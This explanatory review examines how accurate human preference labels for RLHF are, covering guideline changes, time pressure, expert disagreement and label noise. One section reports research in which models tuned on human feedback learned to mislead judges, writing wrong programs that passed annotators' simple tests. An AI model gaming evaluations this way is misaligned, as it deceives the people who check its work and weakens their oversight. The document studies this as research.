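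Changing the rules during a project can damage preference data even if every annotator follows them perfectly. For example, a project might first tell annotators to put helpfulness first and later to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. For requests like the one for a fake doctor's note in the section on the first assistants, the combined data might then have 40% of labels favoring the fake note and 60% favoring the polite refusal. A reward model trained on these labels would ideally predict the refusal with 60% probability, which corresponds to a score advantage of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. The mixed labels would therefore produce only a weak preference for the refusal, compared with an advantage of about 2.9 if 95% of the labels had favored it.

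Mercor recommends numbering every version of the instructions and recording which one applied to each label. The developer can then discard or relabel items labeled under old versions, and reviewers can avoid penalizing annotators for choices that were correct when they made them.

The workers' accounts show that some annotators couldn't keep up with changing guidelines, but not how many of their labels were wrong as a result. It is therefore unclear how often these changes harm real datasets.

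A lack of context may add to annotators' confusion. Mercor advises telling them what a project is for and how the customer will use the data. The writer in the 凤凰网 feature said nobody had told her this on her first Mercor project, and that managers called the customer only "the client".

### Too little time to check

In 2023, leaked documents described how contractors rated answers from Bard, Gemini's predecessor. Fortune (2023), carrying a Bloomberg story, reported that workers without specific expertise assessed answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws, sometimes with only three minutes per answer. The guidelines let them judge some answers from their own knowledge or a quick web search. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* quotes the guidelines: "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check."

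That instruction could be reasonable for judging tone, or if someone else checked the facts, but it is a poor fit for medication doses. One Appen contractor had already warned Congress that the pace would make Bard "faulty" and "dangerous". More recent accounts describe similar pressure at GlobalLogic. According to AllMind, a website that summarized the Guardian's report, the time per task was cut from 30 minutes to as little as 10.

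In the union's survey, 69% of respondents had to meet average time estimates, and more than half of those said the estimates were often too short for accurate work. Some workers believed they were not paid for time beyond the estimate. If so, a rater on $14 an hour who took ten minutes on a five-minute task would earn $7 an hour. A former worker said that on some Outlier projects, tasks that ran past their maximum time expired and paid nothing.

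Time pressure probably leads annotators to prefer fluent responses with mistakes like the one in the Curie pair, which takes a minute's search to find. Most annotators in a hurry would miss it, so collecting three labels instead of one would not help. The deadline would also keep annotators from checking dates and categories, even if they had been trained to.

Nobody in these accounts tested whether giving annotators more time makes them more accurate, and neither did OpenAI after it blamed the pace of collection in 2019. The survey recorded only workers' opinions about their accuracy. A vendor could test this cheaply by giving two similar groups of annotators the same known-answer items, with three minutes for one group and ten for the other.

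More than 60% of the respondents also said they sometimes skip tasks or pass them on because of the time estimates. Skipping can protect accuracy, but long answers will then be missing from the data more often than short ones.

GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, used to tell raters to skip tasks in subjects such as coding or math if they lacked critical expertise, according to Android Authority, which cited TechCrunch. AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that in late 2024 Google began encouraging raters to judge the parts they understood instead. Someone who can't follow a proof can still judge its layout and tone, so this change probably leads to higher ratings for wrong answers that are well presented.

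In an interview quoted in the union's report, a GlobalLogic rater also said that raters were to ask Gemini instead of doing their own research, and to move on in five minutes. NVIDIA's 2025 guidelines forbid AI tools for this kind of work. If Gemini had learned the error about Curie's prize, a rater who relied on it would confirm the error, and the developer would record the result as a human judgment.

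### Pressure to agree with reviewers

Annotators who think a reviewer is wrong need a way to object. A former Outlier worker with expertise in business told the union that a reviewer who lacked that expertise had marked down their work. Managers discouraged appeals because of the work involved, and advised workers to raise their average by completing more good tasks. Another worker often didn't know why reviewers had rejected a task, and asked, "How can you improve if you don’t know that?"

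Of the survey's respondents, 31% had been suspended, and 88% of those received no pay during the suspension. In the suit against Scale, Clarkson Law Firm alleges that workers who raised concerns about conditions, pay or processes were more likely to lose their position. Scale disputed the suit's claims.

If a vendor tests annotators on 100 hidden reference items and five of the reference labels are wrong, an annotator who judges every item correctly scores 95%. That misses a target of 97%, like the one the GlobalLogic worker described. An annotator who has learned to predict the reviewers' labels scores 100%. The vendor's quality score would rise if it suspended the first annotator and kept the second.

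This is an illustration, and no source gives the share of wrong reference labels at any vendor. Most rejected work may well deserve rejection, and suspending careless annotators can improve the data. But arguments like those in OpenAI's chat room in 2020 can reveal a bad reference item. A vendor that recorded appeals and how often the annotator was right would know whether its reviewers were correcting annotators' mistakes or training annotators to make them.

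## Does agreement with researchers show that labels are accurate?

Agreement with researchers does not by itself show that labels are accurate. In the hidden test with five wrong reference labels, the annotator who judged every item correctly scored lower than the one who had learned to predict the reviewers. If each comparison has one right answer, simple arithmetic shows how much agreement and accuracy can differ. Some comparisons have no right answer, and then it matters whose judgment the labels are supposed to record.

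### The arithmetic

Suppose every item is a choice between two answers, one of which really is better. Let $r$ be the share of items on which the researcher picks the better answer. Let $p$ be the annotator's accuracy on those items, and $q$ the annotator's accuracy on the rest, where the researcher is wrong. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = rp + (1-r)q$$

The annotator agrees with the researcher when both are right and also when both are wrong, because with only two options two wrong people must have picked the same answer. So

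$$\text{agreement} = rp + (1-r)(1-q)$$

Subtracting one from the other leaves

$$\text{agreement} - \text{accuracy} = (1-r)(1-2q)$$

If an annotator correctly labels more than half of the items the researcher got wrong, their agreement rate with the researcher is lower than their accuracy. If they label fewer than half of those items correctly, it is higher. The difference between agreement and accuracy can't be larger than the researcher's error rate.

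In this invented example, the researcher is right on 850 of 1,000 items:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator right where the researcher is right (850 items) | 680 (80%) | 765 (90%) |
| Annotator right where the researcher is wrong (150 items) | 120 (80%) | 35 (23%) |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement with the researcher | 71% | 88% |

For agreement to rise by 17 points while the labels get no better, annotators have to pick up the researcher's mistakes more readily than the researcher's good judgment. That is plausible when the mistakes come from a simple habit, such as never checking dates or prize categories. Feedback from a researcher with this habit on pairs like the one about Marie Curie will favor the better-written answer, and an annotator who used to spend a minute searching will learn to stop checking. The researcher's strengths may take much longer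 to teach.

Plain imitation does less damage. An annotator who starts at 80% accuracy and learns to copy this researcher perfectly ends at 85% accuracy and 100% agreement. Someone who starts at 60% gains 25 points. But an attorney who is right on 95% of legal comparisons would lose ten points by copying the researcher. This is a reason for caution, because developers now hire professionals for knowledge their own researchers lack.

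Medical researchers face the same problem when they judge a new diagnostic test against an older, imperfect one. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* explains that the new test usually looks worse than it is if the two tests' errors are unrelated, and can look better if their errors tend to fall on the same cases. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example in which the reference test detects half of all infections and the new test detects 80%. Measured against the reference, the new test appears to detect 80% if the errors are unrelated, but 96% if they are moderately correlated.

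### What OpenAI's 77% could mean

In OpenAI's 2020 summarization project, annotators agreed with researchers on 77% of pairs and researchers agreed with each other on 73%. Estimating accuracy from these rates requires assumptions, for example that all the researchers are equally accurate and everyone's mistakes are independent. Under those assumptions, two researchers with accuracy $r$ agree with probability $r^2 + (1-r)^2$, which equals 0.73 when $r$ is about 0.84. An annotator with accuracy $a$ agrees with a researcher with probability $0.84a + 0.16(1-a)$, which equals 0.77 when $a$ is about 0.90.

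On this reading, the annotators were more accurate than the people who had trained them. That could be true, since they did the task for a living. But the 73% agreement rate has a standard error of four points. If the true rate was 77%, researchers and annotators were both about 87% accurate. If it was 69%, researchers were about 81% accurate and annotators about 94%.

The assumption of independent mistakes is consistent with one rough check. Stiennon and colleagues took the most common of three labels on some pairs, which raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. If the researchers were right 84% of the time, an annotator who agreed with them 72% of the time would be right about 82% of the time. The majority of three such annotators making independent mistakes would be right about 92% of the time and would agree with researchers on 78% of items. That is close to the observed 77%,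 although the 84% comes from a different set of pairs.

The calculation would give the same numbers if "the better summary" meant only "the summary the researchers as a group tend to favor". It measures how much people vary around a common answer and can't show whether that answer is right. Suppose the researchers' shared standard picks the worse summary in one pair out of ten. The annotators' 90% is then the rate at which they match that standard, and their accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, but every agreement rate stays the same. The researchers taught the annotators themselves, so they could easily have passed on any leaning they shared.

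Annotators may also have learned particular researchers' mistakes. If the researchers were 84% accurate and annotators correctly labeled only 30% of the comparisons the researchers got wrong ($q = 0.3$), the formula puts the annotators' accuracy at 0.77 − 0.16 × 0.4, or about 71%. Over all possible values of $q$, 77% agreement with an 84% accurate researcher is consistent with any annotator accuracy from 61% to 93%.

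If the better summary were obvious to everyone in 46% of pairs and everyone guessed on the rest, two people would agree on 73% of pairs, but each would be right on 73%, not 84%. Real pairs surely vary in difficulty, though less sharply than this, so the estimates of 84% and 90% are probably too high.

Researchers may plausibly pass their errors on to annotators. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) argues that in benchmarks of language understanding, biases that look like the annotators' own begin in the instructions the dataset's creators wrote. It did not study preference data, and it does not show which reading of OpenAI's figures is correct. Finding out would have required testing the annotators on pairs whose answer did not depend on the researchers.

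### Whose judgment is a label supposed to record?

Using agreement with researchers to measure accuracy assumes that one answer is better. That is a safe assumption for a factual question, such as the category of a Nobel Prize, but a doubtful one for tone. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes three roles for annotators, who can extend the designers' judgment, supply evidence about facts or a community's views, or exercise authority of their own. The paper works out what each role means for choosing, instructing and checking annotators, and the consequences for training follow fairly directly.

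| Role of the annotator | Example | What training is for | Agreement with researchers as a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension: choose as the designers would | Should the assistant sound excited or neutral? | Teaching the designers' choices and their reasons | Suitable |
| Evidence about facts | Is this medication dose correct? | Teaching ways to check, and subject knowledge | Only as good as the researchers' own knowledge |
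| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat slurs from a popular song? | Explaining the question without suggesting an answer | Unsuitable |
| Authority: decide on behalf of the public | Should the assistant take sides on a political controversy? | Explaining the task and what depends on it | Unsuitable |

Under extension, the researchers are right by definition, so $r$ is 1, the gap in the formula disappears, and agreement is accuracy. But OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so one researcher's quick choice is a noisy measure of what the group would settle on after discussion. The estimates of 84% and 90% make the most sense as answers to the narrower question of how often a researcher or an annotator matches the group's settled view.

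Under the evidence model, annotators are useful because they know something the designers do not. Annotators who independently report their own judgments therefore give more information than annotators who have learned to predict one person. Under the authority model, annotators are something like a small legislature, with standing because they represent the people affected. *Three Models* lists calibration through worked examples among the practices that suppress the independence this standing depends on. Under either model, the most thorough onboarding described in the earlier sections could do harm.

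Real projects mix the models. *Three Models* classes OpenAI's work on InstructGPT as extension, because its researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", and Anthropic's first assistant as evidence, because annotators interpreted "helpful" for themselves. But OpenAI also told annotators to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying by whose standard, so an annotator could reasonably have applied company policy, a personal view or the public's. The paper suggests, without offering data, that this kind of vagueness may partly explain why agreement is often low. If so, some of the gain from training may come just from telling annotators whose standard to apply.

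The paper also warns that if a company trains annotators toward its own choices and then presents their labels as the independent judgment of many people, it appears to share responsibility for the model's behavior while keeping nearly all the control.

### What detailed guidelines can and can't settle

A developer can settle whose standard applies by writing it down. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call annotation prescriptive when guidelines encode one view and annotators apply it, and descriptive when annotators report their own views. They randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20, and each group labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

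| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among more than two people, corrected for chance. Detailed guidelines raised agreement a great deal, but a short definition did not. People given the definition disagreed over much the same posts as those asked for their feelings, so they had probably fallen back on their own views. The experiment assigned instructions at random, which makes it much better evidence of cause and effect than anything in OpenAI's records.

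The experiment varied the guidelines, not practice or feedback, and measured only agreement. The guidelines decide what counts as hateful, so accuracy means nothing more than following them. Guidelines with a narrower definition might have produced the same 94% agreement on quite different labels. Röttger and colleagues see an advantage in a written standard, because anyone can read it and object to it. OpenAI's 2020 instructions, by contrast, left annotators to learn through practice how to weigh one quality of a summary against another. Practice may produce just as much agreement, but outsiders can't inspect a standard that exists only in annotators' habits.

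Descriptive work is meant to record people's different views, so agreement is a poor measure of how careful the annotators were. A low rate may mean that they hold different views or that some of them were careless.

Training doesn't always make annotators agree, even when they are experts who share a rubric. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses to invented mental health messages on eight scales. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes reviewing the scales, rating practice examples and discussing their differences. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in ratings that reflects real differences between responses, still ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the usual minimum of 0.40. Disagreement was greatest on responses to psychosis, suicide and self-harm.

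One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 out of 5 for boundaries and disclaimers. In an interview, this psychiatrist explained that they gave high scores only to responses that explicitly reminded the user they were talking to an AI and not a professional. A colleague was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and did not pose as therapy. The stricter psychiatrist gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that the colleague gave a 4.

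Jafari and colleagues conclude that the experts understood their instructions but held different clinical philosophies, and that better training would therefore not have removed the disagreement. I think that is only half right. Adding a sentence to the rubric saying whether a response needs the explicit reminder would probably have closed most of this gap. Agreement would have risen sharply, but we would still not know which kind of response is safer for patients. The study had only three raters and one session, and the researchers accept that longer calibration might have made the ratings more consistent on the surface.

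### How much written principles leave open

Most guidelines consist of general principles. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such principles decide a comparison. The study used two public safety datasets, Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons and PKU-SafeRLHF, and 21 principles, such as being helpful, avoiding harm and protecting free speech. For each principle, OpenAI's GPT-4o judged which of two replies followed it better, or whether neither did.

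The principles conflicted on 15–20% of pairs. In one such pair, a user with no experience wants to invent some for a résumé. One reply asks whether the résumé is bad because the user hasn't done the things it claims, and the other offers to help fix it. "Be helpful" favors the offer, while a principle about the common good favors the question. An annotator has to rank the principles to choose, and if the guidelines don't rank them, training can only pass on the researchers' own ranking. On other pairs, none of the principles favored either reply, so any label is based on something other than the principles.

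Even when every principle that favored a reply favored the same one, annotators chose the other in 28.9% of Anthropic's pairs. In the PKU data, they did so in 14.4% of pairs when judging overall preference and 20.0% when judging helpfulness alone. Reward models trained on Anthropic's labels contradicted the principles in about 22% of pairs. Some of the annotators' choices were probably mistakes, but Buyl and colleagues go too far in calling them arbitrary, because the annotators had not worked from these 21 principles and the researchers relied on GPT-4o to decide which reply each principle favored. When asked simply which reply was better, GPT-4o contradicted the principles less than 1% of the time, which mostly shows that it was consistent with its own verdicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted them in 9.3% of Anthropic's pairs and DeepSeek-V3 in 15.6%.

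Training could plausibly improve accuracy on pairs where the principles favor the same reply, because an annotator who picks the other one has either overlooked something or is using a different standard. On pairs where the principles conflict, higher agreement with researchers would show that annotators had learned a ranking of the principles.

### Assessing annotators without a true label

If preferences have no true label, a company still needs to know whether its annotators are paying attention. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model an annotator who judges a share $\eta$ of the items carefully and flips a coin on the others. Even careful people differ, so a careful label is a random draw from the range of views in the population. The chance that this annotator matches an expert is

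$$P(\text{match with expert}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bar{c}\,\eta$$

where $\bar{c}$ measures how strongly careful annotators and the expert lean the same way. It is near 0 for close calls and near 1 when the better answer is clear to both.

Suppose that on every pair, careful annotators and the expert each pick the more popular answer 75% of the time. Then $\bar{c}$ is 4 × 0.25 × 0.25, or 0.25. A perfectly careful annotator matches the expert on 62.5% of items, and an otherwise careful annotator who flips a coin on a fifth of them matches on 60%. Telling these two people apart would take thousands of items. Using preference probabilities estimated from real data, Liu and colleagues calculate that even an ideal check would need 100 to 500 items per annotator on three of four datasets, and far fewer on the fourth, where most preferences were clear. This helps explain why a few dozen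 hidden reference items can be enough when their answers are certain. For ordinary preference items, Liu and colleagues point out that a company that could afford so many expert checks could have the experts do the labeling, and would still need someone to assess the experts.

Their alternative is to show annotators some items twice. The chance that the two labels match is

$$P(\text{match with self}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\delta)\,\eta$$

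where $\delta$ captures how often a careful person wavers. With $\delta$ at 0.1, the perfectly careful annotator repeats 95% of the labels and the one who sometimes flips a coin repeats 86%. This difference is much easier to detect, and the annotator is free to disagree with the expert.

However, repeated items measure consistency, not accuracy. Someone who always picks the longer answer without reading either would repeat every label, and so would someone who remembered the first round. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a less obvious case, in which an annotator who consistently reads "helpful" as "informative" gives stable labels based on the wrong criterion. Repeated items can't reveal this, but asking annotators how they interpret the criteria can.

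Inconsistent annotators also aren't necessarily careless. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of survey research showing that people often answer without having an opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever comes to mind. In two datasets they analyzed, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Screening annotators for consistency can therefore change what a model learns from a dataset, but the reversals don't show which verdicts were right. When annotators have no preference, training may make them consistent by giving them a rule to follow, such as NVIDIA's instruction to favor the shorter answer in a tie.

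### When the researchers' intentions define the task

Agreement with researchers is a reasonable target when the researchers are entitled to decide what they want. Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary by their own judgments, and no outside authority can say how much detail a 48-token summary should give up for brevity. Annotators who prefer fuller summaries aren't wrong, but they are doing a different task from the one OpenAI was paying for. Agreement with the researchers therefore directly measures how well annotators do the job.

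*Three Models* adds that a developer has a legitimate interest in how its product talks to people, and that keeping the choices with the developer makes it clear who is responsible for them. Röttger and colleagues make the practical argument that a social media company enforcing a content policy needs labels that follow the policy, whatever annotators think of it. Data that neither record the range of people's views nor consistently apply one view are of little use for either purpose.

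Researchers usually want labels to reflect the facts as well as their own preferences. OpenAI's criteria for a summary, for example, included accuracy. If a researcher preferred a summary without noticing an invented detail, and an annotator pointed it out, the researcher would presumably want to change the label. OpenAI's researchers similarly came to agree with annotators about some news summaries. *Three Models* says that designers who want labels to track an objective standard should choose annotators who are good at finding the facts, rather than those who most resemble the designers.

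Researchers can decide how much accuracy should count against brevity, but their decision doesn't make a false statement true. A project could use agreement to assess judgments of taste and policy, and check facts independently. OpenAI's comparisons recorded only one overall choice for each pair, so the 77% agreement rate doesn't distinguish a shared taste for short summaries from a shared failure to notice an invented detail.

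## Have trained annotators been checked against known answers?

Researchers have checked trained annotators in a few kinds of work where a proof, a program test or a planted error determines the correct label, regardless of the researchers' opinion. Even experienced people who had passed a test or a practice round often missed errors. None of these studies included a similar group that had skipped the preparation, so they show how accurate annotators were afterwards but not how much the preparation helped. The next section covers experiments that compared annotators with and without preparation.

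### Mathematics, one step at a time

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes PRM800K, OpenAI's public set of about 800,000 labels on individual steps in a model's solutions to difficult math problems. Annotators marked each step positive, neutral or negative.

In one problem, the denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. A correct solution reaches 5x = 6x − 14, so the numerator is 14. If the model had written 5x = 6x − 7, an annotator should have marked that step negative and stopped, because labeling in the main phase of the project ended at the first mistake. Annotators could also see the correct answer, so they would have known to look for an error if the model's final answer was 7.

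Before the main phase, OpenAI had each annotator label 30 math solutions in which researchers had marked the steps that could reasonably be called incorrect. It admitted only those who agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time. It then hid 10 to 20 more such problems in each of ten rounds of work, removed annotators whose quality had fallen too far, and wrote teaching material about common mistakes. The standard was still the researchers' judgment, but people disagree less about algebra than about qualities such as the tone of an email.

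The paper gives no accuracy rate for the annotators, although its data could be used to check them. OpenAI mostly showed them solutions that its current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. Apart from occasional grading errors, each of these solutions had at least one bad step, so anyone who approved every step had missed something. This check would still overstate the annotators' skill, because they knew the right answer, which someone comparing two chatbot replies usually doesn't.

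Indirect evidence suggests that the step labels were good. OpenAI used a reward model trained on them to choose among many solutions to each of 500 held-out problems, and 78.2% of the chosen solutions had the right final answer. On 234 questions from recent math and science exams, it chose correctly 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained only on whether final answers were correct. The second model had about ten times as much training data. These results don't show how often a single annotator was right, because a reward model can average out individual mistakes.

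### Bugs planted by other annotators

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested annotators from the pool that produced OpenAI's training data for ChatGPT. Some annotators inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one. Others then reviewed the code without knowing what was wrong with it.

The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each answer. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline tasks. These conditions were far better than those of some of Bard's raters, who had three minutes per answer. Even so, the reviewers caught substantially fewer of the planted bugs than either ChatGPT or CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI had trained to criticize code.

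After reading the reviews, the researchers concluded that the main reason was that people working alone made fewer comments. The second reason was missing knowledge, for example of particular Python libraries, and the third was the difficulty of the bugs. Training could plausibly get people to write fuller reviews, but it is easier to hire people who know a library than to teach it in a short course.

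The planted bugs were harder to spot than most of the errors annotators had caught in ordinary work. The people planting them had to check that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. The ordinary errors are too easy a test, since someone had already found them. The catch rate for typical mistakes in model-written code probably falls between the rates for these two sets.

A smaller experiment came closer to ordinary preference labeling. Annotators saw two solutions to a programming problem, one that passed the official tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running any code. Their accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder. The researchers sought out pairs that people would find difficult, so the results don't show how accurate annotators are on an average pair.

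The study also hints that annotators share blind spots. The researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that an annotator had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique and, in 24% of these cases, found a fault that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second annotator gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time.

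These figures aren't directly comparable, because CriticGPT had picked out the suspicious answers. Some of the faults may also have been imaginary, since OpenAI's blog post about the study acknowledges that annotators sometimes mislabel answers after a model shows them a bug that isn't there. But if CriticGPT was usually right, a project that relied on a second opinion would have accepted many flawed answers as settled.

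### Approving wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people judged a model's output before and after the model was tuned on human feedback or an imitation of it. The model answered questions about long passages and wrote programs. Readers with no time limit had already determined the correct answers to the questions, and a program counted as correct if it passed every test in a benchmark.

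For the reading task, the researchers hired 45 native English speakers, many of them teachers, writers or editors. Each judged ten practice items. The researchers then dropped annotators with very low accuracy, especially those who simply agreed with the model, and kept 35. They also hired 20 programmers, mostly students, and kept 10 after a similar practice round. Annotators earned more for correct judgments and had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program.

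| Task and source of the reward | Judgments wrong, before and after tuning | Wrong outputs approved, before and after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, people's judgments of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, preferences of general chatbot users | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Tuning barely improved the model's accuracy, but it raised people's approval of its outputs by 6 to 14 percentage points.

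The three-minute limit must explain part of the high error rate on reading. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which nobody can read carefully in that time. But the limit was the same before and after tuning, so it can't explain the increase by itself. A loss of effort can't explain it either, because the readers used their full three minutes both times and the programmers spent slightly longer on the tuned model's code.

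The programmers wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests for each program, and the tuned model learned to write programs that passed tests like these. In one case, the tuned model wrote a wrong program that passed every test the annotator tried but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untuned model's program, also wrong, passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the annotator's first one.

A practice round that taught people to try large and unusual inputs might have caught more such programs. Wen and colleagues did not test this or compare more and less capable annotators. When they tuned a model on actual correctness instead, its accuracy improved, and the share of its wrong outputs that people approved rose much less. The problem therefore came largely from rewarding what looked right to people.

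In the experiment, a short practice round did not protect annotators from a model tuned to please people. The experiment did not test how those annotators' own labels would have changed the model, because the programming reward only imitated human judgment and the reward models for reading were trained on other people's choices. The models were also small by today's standards.

### Physicians, lawyers and programmers

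Professional knowledge doesn't guarantee accurate judgments either. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 Python programmers evaluated assertions, which are lines of code that state what should be true at a given point in a program. They judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about as confident in both cases.

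Physicians did somewhat better on questions in their own field. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 physicians in dermatology made 736 decisions and got 70.8% right unaided. After seeing an AI system's answer and its sources, they got 82.6% right. They corrected 110 wrong decisions but changed 23 right ones to wrong. The gain came from assistance rather than instruction, so it might not last without the AI system. The result also suggests that the rule against AI tools in NVIDIA's 2025 guidelines, which keeps human judgment independent, may reduce accuracy.

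For *MEDEC* (2024), two doctors searched 569 clinical notes for medical errors. Both detected errors more accurately than the best AI model tested. Two people are too few to say much about doctors in general, and the models are now two years old.

Legal work is harder to check in this way. In *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of law exam questions, three legal experts received brief calibration instructions and rated 50 answers from 0 to 10. Their ratings differed by nearly two points on average, with a weighted kappa of 0.49, and don't show which expert was right. *MENLO* (2025), a study of how natural model answers sound in 47 languages, has a similar limit. It compared vendors' annotators with "gold" labels from experts who had received close, repeated training, so the standard itself depended on onboarding.

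Self-reported expertise may be a poor guide to accuracy. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested whether people could tell if "they" referred to one person or several. Crowdworkers who described themselves as experts in English scored 68.5%, and those who did not scored 69.0%. A group of local students with English-language expertise scored 80.8%. The researchers suspect that the recruiting platform had not made clear that "expertise" meant linguistics. A short test using questions with known answers would have been more informative than asking about expertise.

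These people weren't a random sample of those who produce preference data, and most of them weren't choosing between two answers, so their scores can't be averaged into one figure for annotator accuracy. The scores still make it risky to assume that a qualified person with enough practice will usually notice what is wrong.

### Why reward-model accuracy is a weak substitute

Developers more often report how accurately their reward models predict labels held back from the training data, as Meta did for Llama 2. Any mistake that annotators share will be in both the training data and the test labels.

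Suppose annotators label 100 test pairs, each with one better answer. On 15 pairs, they all choose a fluent answer with a false statement, like the one about Marie Curie. On another 10 pairs, individual annotators make random mistakes. A reward model that learned the shared habit perfectly and ignored the random mistakes would match the labels on 90 pairs but be right on only 85. A reward model that was right on all 100 would match the labels on only 75, so it would look worse when judged by the labels.

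The table shows what two kinds of training would do if the developer then trained a new reward model on the new labels.

| | Labels that are right | Reward model matches the labels | Reward model is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75 | 90 | 85 |
| Training removes the random slips | 85 | 100 | 85 |
| Training removes the shared habit | 90 | 90 | 100 |

Removing the habit improved the reward model and removing the slips did not, but a developer who looked only at the match with the labels would conclude the opposite.

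Real data will be less tidy, but Wen and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their programmers' verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with each other, 0.59 with the rule "passes the two simplest tests", and 0.49 with whether the program was actually correct. Judged against these verdicts, a reward model that followed the rule would have scored higher than one that always identified the correct programs.

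Lightman and colleagues avoided this problem by grading the final answers that their reward model selected. Solutions with bad reasoning can still pass this check if they reach the right answer, but the check doesn't depend on what the annotators believed. Benchmarks such as RewardBench also help because their labels don't come from the annotators being tested, though somebody still had to decide which answer was better.

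### What happens when researchers add wrong labels

Researchers can also estimate the value of accurate labels by corrupting some on purpose. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) swapped the chosen and rejected answers in 30% of the training pairs in four public datasets. Reward models trained on the altered data kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy on held-out labels, and the researchers called the datasets "extremely noise invariant".

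That description is too generous for the lower end of the range. A reward model whose best accuracy was 70% would fall to about 55% if it kept only 79% of that accuracy, and guessing gives 50%. At the upper end, it would still reach about 67%.

The arithmetic explains why random errors do limited damage. Suppose people prefer an answer with probability $p$, and someone then reverses a random share $n$ of the labels. The preference in the data becomes

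$$p' = p(1-n) + (1-p)n, \quad\text{so}\quad p' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2n)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If 90% of people prefer answer B and 30% of the labels are reversed, 66% of the labels still favor B. With enough data, the reward model ranks the answers in the same order, but its predictions are less confident. Shen and colleagues found that predictions moved toward 50% as the noise increased. The unchanged ranking may help explain why OpenAI gained nothing in 2020 by removing the labels of annotators who agreed less with others.

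*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similar result for reward models trained on graded preferences. Corrupting 25% of the labels at random lowered average accuracy on RewardBench from 84.3% to 80.4%. With completely random labels, accuracy fell to 53.2%.

The effect of additional wrong labels on the language model depends on how noisy the data already are. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) tuned a small model on summaries and dialogue with different shares of wrong labels. They measured the win rate, which is how often the tuned model's output scored higher than the untuned model's. Below 30% noise, raising the share of wrong labels by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. With 45% of the labels wrong,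 tuning still did more good than harm.

By these figures, better-trained annotators would help most on a project with very noisy labels. Anthropic's public preference data may come from such a project. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of its labels are noisy, close to the 37% disagreement Anthropic's researchers found in their own small check. But some of these labels may reflect differences of opinion rather than errors.

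Some labels seem to favor the worse response. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that the 20% of data with the weakest preferences, by the paper's measure, made the reward model worse, and that reversing those labels improved its results on validation data. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) likewise found that training on a cleaner subset could produce a better tuned model.

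Gao and colleagues judged labels as right or wrong using a larger reward model trained on the original human preferences. If the original annotators tended to overlook mistakes in fluent answers, this "gold" model probably did too, and the experiment would have counted the resulting wrong labels as correct. Shen and colleagues had the same problem with their held-out labels.

The added noise also differs from the errors that training is meant to correct. Random reversals affect all kinds of answers equally. Gao and colleagues also made errors more common on close pairs, with similar results, but no version of their noise consistently favored one kind of bad answer. Real annotators' errors may do so. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in an annotator's state during a session bias labels in a consistent direction, and that this bias carries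 over to the reward model.

Even a low error rate can matter, depending on where the errors occur. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), human annotators mislabeled 5–10% of comparisons of a program's play. The errors had little effect in most games but did significant harm in one, Montezuma's Revenge.

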